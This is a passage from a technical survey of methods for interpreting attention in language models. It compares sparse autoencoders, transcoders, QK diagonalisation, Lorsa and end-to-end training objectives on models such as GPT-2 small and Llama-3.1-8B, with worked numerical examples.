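plus a term for the interaction of the key features with the query bias b_Q. The softmax cancels interactions with the key bias. All mask values start at 1. The loss is the KL divergence from the true pattern plus an L0.5 penalty on the mask, so pairs that don't help to reproduce the pattern fade out.

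Wynroe and Sharkey applied the method to layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small, counting from 0. Between 14 and 20 features were active per token on each side. The mask kept between 25,000 and 51,000 of the 69 million entries, or less than 0.1%.

The 99.9% figure overstates how selective the mask was. Most features were never active after training, so any entry that involves one of them can be removed without effect. Wynroe and Sharkey give numbers of live features that imply such entries make up about 98 to 99% of the table. They put the share removed among entries for live features at 80 to 90%, which is still a large reduction. There were also far fewer active features to begin with. With 14 to 20 on each side, one score has 196 to 400 pair terms even before masking, compared with 2,500 in QK attribution with 50 active features per token.

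The L0 is also far below the 91 that Farrell needed for the queries of one GPT-2 head, even though these transcoders serve all twelve heads in a layer. Some of the difference may come from the L0.5 penalty, since Farrell used L1. An early trial by Wynroe and Sharkey gives a closer comparison. They trained on squared error and needed about 16,000 features to get patterns of similar quality. They spent little time on this trial and think those dictionaries were probably not well tuned, so the sevenfold difference in size is only a rough indication. A better test would tune both objectives equally and compare pattern error at the same L0 and dictionary size.

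It is less certain how faithful the reconstructed attention patterns are. Wynroe and Sharkey spliced them into the model and recovered almost all the performance it loses when the pattern is set to zero. But they point out that zeroing the pattern does not hurt the model very much, so this baseline is easy to beat. The patterns looked accurate, with small discrepancies where a head spreads its attention widely.

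Engineers train on this target to reduce the computation needed to process long texts. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a model with an extra set of small queries and keys, used to select which parts of the text the main heads attend to. Training minimizes the KL divergence between the extra set's attention pattern and the main one. But these queries and keys are ordinary vectors without sparse features, so the method isn't evidence about whether a small dictionary suffices.

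The table of pairs could become an obstacle in larger models. It grows with the product of the two dictionary sizes, so two dictionaries of 16,000 features each would need about 3 billion entries for twelve heads. Wynroe and Sharkey worked with only one model and could not say how large a dictionary other models would need.

### Pairing each query feature with one key feature

A scheme called QK diagonalisation avoids the table altogether. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Progress on Attention*, an informal report from Anthropic, pass a head's queries and keys through two encoders and let the i-th query feature interact only with the i-th key feature:

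ŝ = Σ_i f_i(q) g_i(k)

If a head has 2,400 query features and 2,400 key features, pairing them one to one leaves 2,400 possible interactions instead of 5.76 million. Each pair is also a complete hypothesis that a query with one property attends to keys with another.

The singular value decomposition of W_QK already has this form and is exact, with at most 64 pairs per head in GPT-2 small. A learned version is therefore useful only if far fewer than d_head pairs are active at once, which is the standard Jermyn and colleagues set themselves. They trained on the squared error between the attention patterns, with L1 penalties on the query activations, the key activations and their products.

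Jermyn and colleagues struggled to find a set-up that brought the normalised squared error down to about 0.25 while keeping L0 far below d_head. In almost every variant, removing all but roughly a thousand induction features barely changed the error. The other features were almost never active when each head had its own dictionary. When all the heads in a layer shared one dictionary, these features were active but cancelled out, half raising the scores and half lowering them. Larger dictionaries didn't help, although they reduce the error in an ordinary SAE.

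Jermyn and colleagues suspect that a reasonable number of such pairs cannot reproduce how real heads attend, though something may instead have been wrong with their training. Each pair has rank 1, meaning it compares one number from the query with one number from the key. They therefore turned to high-rank features, in which the query and key each produce a short vector and the dot product of the two vectors is added to the attention score.

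Work on the dimensions of single concepts supports their suspicion. Lee and colleagues found nine or ten dimensions for matching an object by its identity, and that number didn't seem to depend on how many objects were in the prompt, so the head apparently doesn't use a separate direction for each object. Rank-1 pairs can imitate such a match with one pair per object, which keeps L0 low but requires a huge dictionary, or with one pair per dimension, which needs only ten pairs but keeps most of them active all the time. A single rank-10 feature would represent the same match.

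The toy model of Lee and colleagues shows when a diagonal scheme fits. They trained heads to match two properties. When the head had enough dimensions for both, each component of the query interacted almost only with its counterpart in the key. When it had too few, the head compressed the two properties together, and different components interacted. A language model head that has to match many things in 64 dimensions may well have too few dimensions to keep them separate.

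In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found query components that each interact with several key components in a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into a sum of rank-1 components, so that every attention score becomes a sum over pairs of query and key components. They trained the components to preserve the model's output and did not target the attention patterns. In one layer, a single query component was active on 96.7% of tokens. Its interaction with one key component made several heads attend to recent tokens, and its interaction with another directed attention to punctuation and line breaks. A different query component, which responded to verbs such as "is" and "seems" after "it" or "there", also interacted with two key components. QK diagonalisation can represent such cases only by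 learning a copy of the query feature for each key feature it interacts with, which raises L0.

Wynroe and Sharkey's results also suggest that the difficulty lies in pairing query features with key features. They let every query feature interact with every key feature, and 14 to 20 features per side seemed to be enough for all twelve heads. But they measured fidelity differently from Anthropic, so it isn't clear that their reconstructed attention patterns would have met Anthropic's standard.

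The choice of loss may have contributed as well, which would favour the second explanation. For small score errors δ_j, the squared error between the patterns is approximately

Σ_j a_j² (δ_j − δ̄)²

The KL divergence, as described earlier, has ½ a_j in place of a_j².

Suppose that half the attention scores are too high by 0.5 and half are too low by 0.5. If the head attends equally to two tokens, the KL divergence and the squared error are both about 0.125. If it attends equally to 100 tokens, the KL divergence is still about 0.125, but the squared error is only about 0.0025. Squared error therefore rewards a dictionary mainly for reconstructing sharply focused attention accurately. Induction heads attend sharply when they find a match, which may partly explain why induction features accounted for most of the effect.

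Some tokens may also have no sparse description. In the toy model of Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, a few pairs of singular vectors accounted for a head's attention only when the features it had learned to match were present. A pattern loss covers every token, including those where these features are absent.

No one seems to have published results for the high-rank version as of late 2026. Luger and colleagues, also at Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that they still doubt whether sums of rank-1 heads can approximate every real head. They guess that most attention behaviours fit into two to six dimensions, though some may need nearly as many as the head has. They propose a small test for any such method, which is to split Claude 3.5 Haiku's line-width head into three simpler heads, one for each of its behaviours, that together reproduce the original.

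### The same pattern with different contents

An attention pattern determines where a head reads but not what it moves. Layer 10 of GPT-2 small contains a name-mover head and a copy-suppression head, which makes the name it attends to less likely. Wynroe and Sharkey found that the same pair of features contributed most to both heads' attention to names. Someone who knew only that pair couldn't tell that the heads have opposite effects.

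Bushnaq and colleagues found something similar for the pair that directs attention to recent tokens. This pair acts in most heads of the layer, but the heads read largely different parts of the residual stream at the tokens they attend to. Their read directions overlapped about as much as those of random matrices, or slightly less. Bushnaq and colleagues call this evidence weak, but it fits the idea that several heads share one attention pattern to move more information together than one head could.

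One reply is that the OV circuit is easy to analyse separately, because once the attention pattern is fixed, a head's output is linear in the values, with no softmax or product of two activations. Wynroe and Sharkey therefore expect it to be simpler than the QK circuit, though they find it unclear how independent the two are. But the separate analyses are hard to connect. In an induction head, the key encodes the previous token and the value encodes the current one. A dictionary trained to reconstruct patterns doesn't need features for the current token's identity, so a researcher needs a second dictionary for the values and a way to link it to the first. Kamath and colleagues use a single dictionary for the residual stream, so the same features can explain both a head's scores and what it contributes to later features.

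There is also some evidence that a head's QK and OV circuits should be studied together. Jermyn and colleagues trained sparse replacements for an attention layer that learn both what information to move and which head moves it. For comparison, they took features from an ordinary SAE and learned only how to move them. Except at very low L0, the SAE features predicted the layer's effect either about as well as the jointly learned features or substantially worse. Jermyn and colleagues concluded that where a head attends and what it moves are probably coupled, and that researchers should study them jointly.

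A pattern loss can also waste capacity, because it penalizes shifts of attention between tokens with the same value, which don't change the head's output. It also gives a pattern error the same weight whether the values are large or close to zero. A loss that compares the reconstructed average, Σ_k â_k v_k, with the head's true weighted average of values would remove both problems, but it would not require the pattern itself to be right, because different patterns can give the same average.

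## The case for reconstructing what heads write

An attention head affects the rest of the model only through the vector it adds to the residual stream. A dictionary trained to reconstruct that vector therefore covers the information that heads move, and it need not represent changes in attention that leave the vector the same.

One way to build such a dictionary is to train an SAE to reconstruct the heads' outputs. Another is to train a sparse network to predict those outputs from the residual stream that the heads read. Reconstruction is simpler, but it does not show how the heads computed the outputs.

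### Copying the mixed values

In 2024, Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on each head's weighted average of values, just before W_O maps it back to the stream. For head h at token q, this average is

z_h = Σ_k A_h(q, k) v_h,k

The researchers joined the averages of a layer's heads (twelve in GPT-2 small) into one vector z and trained one SAE per layer on it. They preferred this to a separate SAE for each head so that a single feature could describe something several heads write together.

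The heads' contributions are still separate in z, so the researchers could credit each feature to particular heads. A feature's direction d_i consists of twelve slices of 64 numbers, one per head. The length of a slice indicates how much of the feature comes from that head:

share of head h = ‖d_i,h‖ / Σ_g ‖d_i,g‖

If a feature's slices have length 0.8 and 0.6 for two heads and zero for every other head, the two heads' shares are 57% and 43%. These shares depend only on the SAE's weights, so they are the same for every text.

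A second calculation, direct feature attribution, shows what activated a feature on a particular text. Before the ReLU, and leaving out biases, the activation of feature i is

w_i^T z = Σ_h Σ_k A_h(q, k) w_i,h^T v_h,k

where w_i is the feature's row of the encoder matrix and w_i,h is the slice for head h. Each term is the contribution of one head reading one token. The group first tried this on a two-layer model, in *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* (2024). One feature of that model predicted the token "board" by induction. A single induction head accounted for 94% of the variance in its activation, mostly by moving information from earlier "board" tokens.

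In GPT-2 small, the SAEs had an L0 between 3 and 21, depending on the layer, and recovered 76 to 99% of the loss. An SAE for one layer of Gemma-2B recovered 75% with an L0 of 90. These percentages aren't directly comparable to the 98.2% recovered by Gao and colleagues' SAE for GPT-4, because the baselines differ. Zeroing one attention layer usually damages a model much less than zeroing the whole residual stream, so the same damage from an SAE lowers the percentage more.

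### Before or after W_O

Kissane and colleagues regarded the choice between reconstructing z and reconstructing the layer's final output as a technicality. They expected to find the same features in both because the output is a linear function of z. That is plausible if the reconstruction is perfect, but an imperfect reconstruction depends on which errors the loss penalizes most.

Put the W_O matrices of all the heads side by side to form one 768 × 768 matrix W, so that the layer's output is W z. If the SAE's error in z is e, the error in the output is W e, and its squared length is

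‖W e‖² = e^T W^T W e

Training after W_O is thus equivalent to measuring the error in z with the weighted loss described earlier, with M = W^T W. If two errors in z have equal length, and W doubles the length of one and halves that of the other, the first will have 16 times the squared length of the second after W_O. Training on the output therefore prioritizes the error that is larger in the residual stream.

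The two targets also differ when heads cancel one another, as the name-mover and copy-suppression heads in layer 10 of GPT-2 small can. An SAE trained on z has to reconstruct both contributions. An SAE trained on the output has to reconstruct only their sum, which may be small, and cannot show that the two heads opposed each other. Training on z therefore suits a study of individual heads, while training on the output better fits the view that only the effect on the residual stream matters.

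Both versions still weight directions without regard to how later layers use them. An SAE could reconstruct most of the variance in the S-inhibition heads' output and still lose the signal that affects the name movers' queries.

### Low-dimensional outputs and dead features

Attention outputs vary in fewer directions than one might expect from their length. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured this with the effective rank. They collected 10 million activation vectors, subtracted the mean, and computed the singular values σ_k of the resulting matrix. With p_k = σ_k / Σ_j σ_j, the effective rank is

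exp( −Σ_k p_k log p_k )

A hundred equal singular values give an effective rank of 100. Two singular values in the ratio 9 to 1 give only 1.4, because one direction dominates.

The effective rank of attention outputs was about 60% of the number of dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The gap appeared in GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, recovering 99% of the loss required only the top 39% of directions in the attention output, but more than 95% of those in the MLP output and the residual stream.

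Much of the compression comes from W_O. Wang, Ge and colleagues split the output's variance in each direction into the variance that z supplies and the factor by which W_O scales it. W_O caused most of the decline in variance in the weakest directions. They suggest that the heads write to overlapping subspaces, so their combined output covers fewer dimensions than the heads have in total. This also means that W^T W is far from a multiple of the identity, so it matters whether the autoencoder reconstructs z or the output.

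The low rank of attention outputs may explain why SAEs trained on them have so many dead features, which are features that never activate. In a public set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, Wang, Ge and colleagues found that SAEs trained on activations with lower effective rank had more dead features, counting a feature as dead if it never activated over 10 million tokens. Training normally starts from random feature directions, many of which lie mostly in parts of the space where the outputs hardly vary.

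They address this by initializing the features in directions along which the outputs vary. They project the random decoder directions onto the subspace spanned by the outputs' strongest singular directions, and use the same directions for the encoder. They also use SparseAdam, an optimizer that leaves a feature's weights unchanged when the feature receives no gradient. In SAEs with a million features, the proportion of dead features fell from 87% to below 1%.

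An SAE with fewer dead features isn't necessarily better. At the largest sizes, the new starting point without SparseAdam left more dead features than a standard extra loss term that revives them, but it gave lower reconstruction error. Many of the revived features therefore can't have contributed much to reconstruction.

Wang, Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown a correlation, not the mechanism. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives another explanation. Identical SAEs had almost no dead features on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. The paper attributes this to a few dimensions with extreme values. If these shift the average activation far from zero, features that point away from the average start with negative activations on every input and receive no gradient. The two explanations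 are compatible. Effective rank is computed after subtracting the mean, so it would not reflect such a shift.

Comparing an output SAE with a residual-stream SAE may be unfair even if their dictionaries are the same size. If 87% of the output SAE's features are dead, the result reflects its initialization as much as its reconstruction target.

### What the output leaves out

Direct feature attribution takes the attention pattern as given, so it can show that a feature became active because a head attended to "board", but not why the head attended there.

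Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku for which this omission matters. In a poem, the head attended from "gleam" at the end of one line to the line break after "dream" in an earlier one. QK attribution showed a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line interacting with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head copied the line break towards the output, as an ordinary induction head would. An SAE on the output could represent the prediction of a line break but not the rhyme, which appears only in the queries and keys.

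Jermyn and colleagues tried attention-output SAEs in attribution graphs, together with transcoders for the MLPs. The graphs showed in which layer and at which token attention had acted. The researchers found this moderately useful, though less than they had hoped, because they could often guess the new features from graphs without them. The features are also not tied to particular heads, since different heads may activate the same feature on different prompts. They appear only at the token that receives the information, not at the token it came from.

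### Multi-token transcoders

Predicting the output from the stream makes both ends of the movement visible. The multi-token transcoder of Jermyn and colleagues does this in three steps:

1. An encoder like that of an SAE computes feature activations f_i(x_k) at every source token k.
2. Each feature has a learned list of head loadings c_ih, which combine the attention patterns of the model's own heads into one pattern for that feature. This pattern moves the activation to the destination token.
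3. A decoder at the destination adds up the feature directions in proportion to the activations that arrive.

Leaving out the bias, the predicted output at token q is

ô_q = Σ_i [ Σ_k Σ_h c_ih A_h(q, k) f_i(x_k) ] d_i

Suppose a feature for names has an activation of 2 at "Mary" and a loading of 0.5 on each of two heads. If these heads attend to "Mary" with weights 0.6 and 0.2, the feature's activation at the destination is 2 × (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.8.

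Training minimizes the squared error of the prediction plus an L1 penalty on the source activations. A second penalty, on negative values before the ReLU, keeps features from dying. The target can be the output of the attention layer alone or the residual stream after the whole layer. When the target is the residual stream, the transcoder has an additional attention pattern in which every token attends only to itself, so it can also approximate the MLP.

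Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Induction features relied mainly on the known induction heads and often had nearly identical loadings. One feature attended to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. Other features had a positive weight on the current token and a negative weight on the previous one. No single attention head can produce this pattern, because softmax weights are never negative.

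The transcoder takes its attention patterns from the model, so it can show which patterns a feature uses but not how the model formed them. A replacement has to compute its own queries and keys to explain how the patterns form.

### Layers with many small heads

Anthropic had tried this before the multi-token transcoders. Its attention replacement layer was an attention layer with many more heads than the original, trained on the squared error between the two layers' outputs. A penalty encouraged each head to be simple:

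( ‖W_QK‖_* ‖W_OV‖_* )^β,  with β between ½ and 1

Here ‖W‖_* is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The exponent β determines when splitting a head lowers the penalty. Suppose two unrelated rules each need a W_QK and a W_OV with nuclear norm 1. In separate heads, their total penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. In a shared head, both norms are 2, and with β = 0.75 the penalty is 4^0.75 ≈ 2.8, so separate heads have the lower penalty. An induction head uses one pattern to copy many kinds of information. If its norms are 3 and 4, its penalty is 12^0.75 ≈ 6.4. Splitting it into four heads, each with the same pattern and a quarter of the copying, would raise the total penalty to 4 × 3^0.75 ≈ 9.1.

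The method found some heads for simple rules and some that seemed to perform induction, but the results stayed messy. Jermyn and colleagues think their training was probably at fault. They had difficulty scaling to large numbers of heads, and they had no clear measure for comparing the many possible losses and settings. They still consider the approach feasible, though not easy.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, got a similar idea to work by restricting the heads more tightly. In their Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), every head h reads the stream along one direction r_h and writes along one direction d_h. Its activation at token q is

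c_h(q) = Σ_k A_h(q, k) r_h^T x_k

where A_h is a new attention pattern that Lorsa learns. At each token, only the K heads with the largest activations write to the output:

ô_q = Σ_{h in top K} c_h(q) d_h

The loss is the squared error between ô_q and the original layer's output. TopK selection replaces a sparsity penalty.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
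| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate Lorsa attention patterns | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |

Lorsa heads have far fewer attention patterns than output directions because they share query and key matrices in groups of 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama. Performance dropped sharply when He, Wang and colleagues reduced the dimensions of the queries and keys, especially below those of the original heads, and giving every Lorsa head its own full-sized matrices would have taken too much compute. A group that shares matrices therefore resembles one original head whose output has been split into sparse directions, although the researchers report that the groups' attention patterns do not merely copy those of the original heads.

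In Pythia, Lorsa recovered narrower versions of known heads, including induction heads for surnames or for particular tokens, name movers, copy-suppression heads, and heads that continue a numerical sequence. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers found arithmetic heads. On the prompt "36+62=", three heads moved information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits of 4, 5 or 6, and the third to last digits of 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. In other heads, all later tokens in a sentence attended to words on a single topic, such as the presidency. In the 2026 conference version, He, Wang and colleagues add induction heads that match characters within tokens instead of whole tokens.

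Most Lorsa heads were inactive, much like the features of SAEs on attention outputs. Wang, Ge and colleagues later reduced the number of inactive heads by initializing each group of Lorsa heads from one original head's query and key matrices and the subspaces that head reads and writes. Lorsa's errors also correlated in size and direction with those of SAEs trained on the same layer, so learning new attention patterns evidently recovered little of what the SAEs had missed.

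Different attention patterns can give the same output, so we can't tell from the loss whether Lorsa's patterns reflect what causes the original model to attend where it does. A Lorsa pattern that differs from every original pattern might reveal a behaviour that the original heads mixed with others, or it might be a different way of computing the same result. Comparing outputs on ordinary text can't distinguish these possibilities, but researchers could do so by changing the input so that the two explanations predict different attention.

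Luger and colleagues point out that attention-output SAEs, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa are all limited because each of their features writes along a single direction. Copying by induction involves many directions, so these methods split it into many features. In the two-layer model, the first attention SAE had almost 600 features of the form "this token is next by induction". A complete set would need about 50,000, one for each token in the vocabulary.

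Jermyn and colleagues grouped transcoder features with similar head loadings to see whether a better number of output directions could be chosen in advance, such as one for simple rules and many for copying. Group sizes followed a smooth power law with no separation into small and large groups, so no particular number stood out.

### Replacing every layer

With a sparse substitute for each attention layer and each MLP, researchers can trace a whole computation through features and draw it as a graph. OpenMOSS, the group that developed Lorsa, combines it with transcoders for the MLPs in its Complete Replacement Models, which date to February 2026 according to the group's software package, *Llamascopium*. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a public tool that draws these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. For each Lorsa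 head in a graph, the tool lists the query features, key features and pairs of features that contributed most to the head's attention.

This addresses the main gap in attention-output SAEs, but it explains the replacement's attention. The explanation applies to Qwen's own heads only to the extent that the replacement matches them. Errors can also build up when every layer is an approximation, as Kamath and colleagues found with multi-token transcoders.

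*Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* describes another full replacement, with an SAE for each attention output and a transcoder that helps predict the outputs of all later MLPs. In one mode, each feature may depend on only a few earlier features, which simplifies the graph. But the attention SAEs still reconstruct outputs that the model's heads have computed, so the graph does not show why the heads attend where they do.

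### One head, one layer or several

All these methods work on at least a whole layer. The main reason is attention superposition, the hypothesis that a model spreads one attention behaviour over several heads while each head takes part in several behaviours. If this is common, a dictionary fitted to one head captures only fragments of those behaviours.

Jermyn and colleagues tested for superposition across heads by restricting each feature of a multi-token transcoder to a single head. At the same squared error, the restricted version usually needed 2 to 4 times as many active features. Its features also looked worse and more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. The team treated this as moderate evidence for superposition. Part of the gap may have a simpler cause, because the unrestricted version can subtract one head's pattern from another's, which would help it fit the output even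 if each behaviour belonged to a single head.

To study behaviours that span layers, Jermyn and colleagues trained SAEs on the value vectors of all heads in layers 4 and 10 of an 18-layer model, the layers with the clearest induction heads. One SAE for both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs at the same error. They call this significant evidence that attention representations extend across layers.

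The joint SAE's lower L0 shows that a shared dictionary needs fewer active features, but it is weaker evidence that heads in layers 4 and 10 cooperate. The residual stream carries information from layer 4 to layer 10, so heads in both layers can read the same feature into their values. Two separate SAEs count that feature twice, while a joint SAE counts it once. This would halve the L0 even if the heads used the information for unrelated purposes.

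Other evidence comes from features that draw on several heads. About 25% of the Lorsa heads that He, Wang and colleagues learned corresponded to more than one original head. One of them, which predicts "you" by induction, divided almost equally between two heads in the same layer of Pythia-160M. But each of those two is itself an induction head, so it can be understood without the other.

*Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* describes a similar case, a feature that is active in questions beginning with "Which". The three heads that contributed most to it all moved information from "Which" tokens. When a text had two such tokens, one head attended mainly to the later one and another divided its attention about equally. The researchers couldn't decide whether the heads shared one behaviour or performed slightly different ones whose outputs added up. They suggest that duplication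 might make a model more reliable, because heads that differ in their other roles are unlikely to all attend elsewhere at the same time.

Luger and colleagues set a stricter standard in May 2026. They want an example of a behaviour that makes little sense in any one head but becomes clear from several heads together. They suspect such cases exist but know of no confirmed example in a real language model. Toy models, including some of Anthropic's, can produce attention superposition, but it isn't clear that heads in real models behave the same way.

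There is better evidence that individual heads play several unrelated roles. Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features with the largest share for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and estimated that at least 90% of the heads do. Ten features can miss a role, so the true proportion could be higher. It could also be lower, because one general role can look like several narrow ones when it is judged from its features, as may be the case for Haiku's answer-selecting head.

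An attention head can have several roles without superposition, because it can write along a different direction for each role, and later layers can then separate the roles without using the outputs of other heads. An MLP neuron writes along only one direction, so if it has two meanings, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. Luger and colleagues found that the line-width head's outputs formed distinct clusters for line breaks, years and long words, as did its queries and keys. They have not established whether other heads share these behaviours.

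The distinction matters for an objective fitted to a single head. If the head merely has several roles, a dictionary for its keys or outputs can give each role its own features. The risk is then fitting or testing the dictionary on a narrow task, as with an objective built around line width.

If several heads share a behaviour, the L1 objective can prevent SAEs trained on single heads from representing it. Suppose the behaviour contributes a vector of length 1 to z, divided equally among four heads, so that each head's slice has length 0.5. If a feature points exactly along a vector of length a and has activation f, the L1 loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 1.2, an SAE trained on all the heads represents the behaviour with an activation of 0.4, while each single-head SAE sets its activation to zero. A smaller λ would let the single-head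 SAEs represent the behaviour, but they would use four active features in total, while the joint SAE would use one.

The same problem affects an error weighted by one head's W_QK or a loss on one head's pattern. An SAE trained on either would represent a shared behaviour only to the extent that the behaviour influences that head. Training on a whole layer avoids this with moderate resources, and researchers can still use the head shares to study heads individually. The case for joining several layers is less settled. An SAE that encodes layers 4 and 10 together uses information from layer 10 to describe layer 4, so its features can't serve directly as steps in a causal account.

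## The case for reconstructing the model's predictions

An SAE can also learn to reconstruct the model's final output instead of the output of any one head or layer. On this view, a feature matters if the model's behaviour depends on it, whichever component uses it. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, argue that ordinary SAEs may learn more about the structure of the dataset than about the network's computation. A large dictionary can always lower the squared error by splitting a feature into narrower ones, whether or not the network treats them differently.

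They found a clear case of wasted capacity in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. The residual stream there varies most along a direction close to that of the unusually long vectors at the first token of a text. When they replaced the component along this direction at all later tokens with one from another text, the model's predictions changed by a KL divergence of only 0.01, the smallest change among the 30 highest-variance directions. An SAE trained on squared error still reproduced this component accurately, and it had a cluster of 593 features that pointed partly away from the direction. An SAE trained mainly to reconstruct the model's predictions had two features in the same region.

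### Three losses

Braun and colleagues compared three ways of training an SAE on the residual stream, keeping the model's weights frozen in all three. In the table, x^(k) is the stream before layer k, and x̂^(k) is the same stream when the SAE's reconstruction replaces x^(l) at layer l. KL is the divergence between the model's predictions with and without this replacement, and S is the L1 sparsity penalty.

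| Training | Loss for GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| Local | ‖x^(l) − x̂^(l)‖² + S |
| End-to-end | KL + S |
| End-to-end with later layers | KL + S + β/(12 − l) Σ_{k=l+1}^{11} ‖x^(k) − x̂^(k)‖² |

Ordinary SAE training is local. End-to-end training instead inserts the SAE's reconstruction into the model, runs the remaining layers, and backpropagates the KL divergence between the original and resulting predictions through those layers to the SAE. A gradient-weighted loss approximates this for small errors, but end-to-end training also handles large ones because it runs the model itself. The pure version has no term for the reconstruction error of x̂^(l), so any reconstruction that leads to the right prediction will do.

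One worry is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers have long judged SAEs by their effect on the model's predictions, so an SAE trained on that effect will score well. Braun and colleagues reply that interpretability research should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, and so should optimize for this directly. That is a good answer for someone who wants to explain the prediction, but someone who studies attention heads also needs the model to reach the prediction in the same way as it does without the SAE.

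### Results on GPT-2 small

The SAEs read the residual stream just before attention in layers 2, 6 and 10, counting from 0. Each started with 46,080 features, 60 for every dimension of the stream, and trained on 400,000 samples of 1,024 tokens. For layer 6, Braun and colleagues selected three SAEs with similar effects on the model's cross-entropy:

| Training | L0 | Features in use | Increase in cross-entropy | Relative length of reconstruction | Training time |
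|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 0.92 | 4 h 45 min |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 0.31 | 11 h 20 min |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 0.56 | 11 h 24 min |

The relative length compares the reconstruction with the true stream and leaves out the first token.

The local SAE needed about 2.5 times as many active features as the end-to-end SAE to reach the same cross-entropy. At any given L0 between 50 and 300, both end-to-end versions raised the cross-entropy by less than 45% as much as the local one. The other layers gave similar results. In layer 10, for example, the local SAE had an L0 of 162.7, compared with 62.3 and 70.2 for the two end-to-end versions at comparable cross-entropy.

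End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, depending on the layer. The extra compute doesn't seem to explain the advantage, because giving the local SAE a larger dictionary or twice as much text barely helped.

Squared error is still a useful guide in some comparisons. Gao and colleagues varied the size of their SAEs at a fixed L0 and found that the KL divergence closely followed a power law in the squared error, so making an ordinary SAE larger also improves the predictions. But these SAEs were all trained with the same loss, and the relationship no longer held when the researchers changed the number of active features after training. Another loss might still do better at the same size.

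### The same prediction by another route

The main objection to pure end-to-end training, which Braun and colleagues raised themselves, is that the later layers might reach the right prediction by a different computation from the original model's. An SAE could learn a feature that exploits a transformation in a later layer that the original model doesn't use, or uses for another purpose.

Their results suggest that something like this happens. The end-to-end SAE in layer 6 had much larger squared errors than the local SAE at every later layer, although both raised the cross-entropy by the same amount. Training with another random seed also gave quite different features, so there are probably many ways to get the same output.

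Part of the error is in the length of the activations. Rescaling them before the comparison greatly improved the variance explained, but the end-to-end SAE still did worse. Normalisation removes the length error from the input to the heads in layer 6, but the layer then adds its output to a stream that is only 31% as long as it should be. An output of the usual length is then about three times as large relative to the rest of the stream as before, which changes what the heads in layer 7 read.

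The objection is stronger for attention heads, because one head can make up for another. Suppose a name mover attends to "Mary" with a weight of 0.6 and adds 3 to the logit of "Mary". After an SAE is spliced in, its attention falls to 0.2 and its contribution to 1, but a second head that used to ignore "Mary" now adds 2. The prediction hasn't changed, so the KL divergence is zero and training on it does nothing to restore either pattern. Wang, Variengien and colleagues showed that GPT-2 small has heads that take over when the name movers fail. Braun and colleagues did not measure individual heads, so their experiments don't show how often end-to-end SAEs rely on such substitutions.

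The later-layer terms are meant to keep the computation on its original path, and by Braun and colleagues' measure they do. The third SAE's errors in the later layers were very close to the local SAE's, though the third SAE needed only about half as many active features. The terms also discourage errors at the SAE's own layer, because the residual stream carries those errors forward unless a head or MLP cancels them.

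The later-layer terms give much weaker protection to a single head. If the two heads in the example are in different layers, the stream between them lacks part of the name mover's output, and the loss penalizes the gap. If they are in the same layer and write the same vector, the sum is correct and the loss is zero. Even when there is a gap, the loss depends on its squared length. A short vector that determines where later heads attend, such as the signal from the S-inhibition heads, therefore adds little to the loss, so the original problem with squared error recurs later in the model.

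The loss gives the least protection to the heads that read the reconstruction first. For an SAE in layer 6, the first later-layer term compares the residual streams only after layer 6's attention and MLP have both run. Both end-to-end SAEs reproduced the direction of the layer 6 stream less accurately than the local SAE did, and after normalisation a head receives little besides the direction. The errors might be in parts of the stream that the heads don't read, but the loss doesn't require this.

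If the later-layer terms are too strong, they can also lead the SAE to learn features that matter less for the output. Braun and colleagues set β to 2.5 in layers 2 and 6 and to 0.05 in layer 10, but did not explore the choice much.

### Short fine-tuning

End-to-end training takes a lot of compute because every step runs the model both with and without the SAE and then sends gradients back through it. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, estimates that this alone takes about four times the compute of ordinary training. Ordinary training can also stop the model at the layer it needs and reuse the same activations for several SAEs. For an SAE in a middle layer, running the whole model doubles the compute again, and training six SAEs without reusing activations multiplies it by six. Together, these factors can multiply the compute needed to collect activations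 by up to 48.

Karvonen's solution is to train on squared error and add the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens, typically 0.5 to 10% of the total:

L = ½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α KL),  with α = ‖x − x̂‖² / KL

Recomputing α for every batch keeps the two terms equal in size. Otherwise they could differ by a factor of 50 to 1,000, depending on the model and layer.

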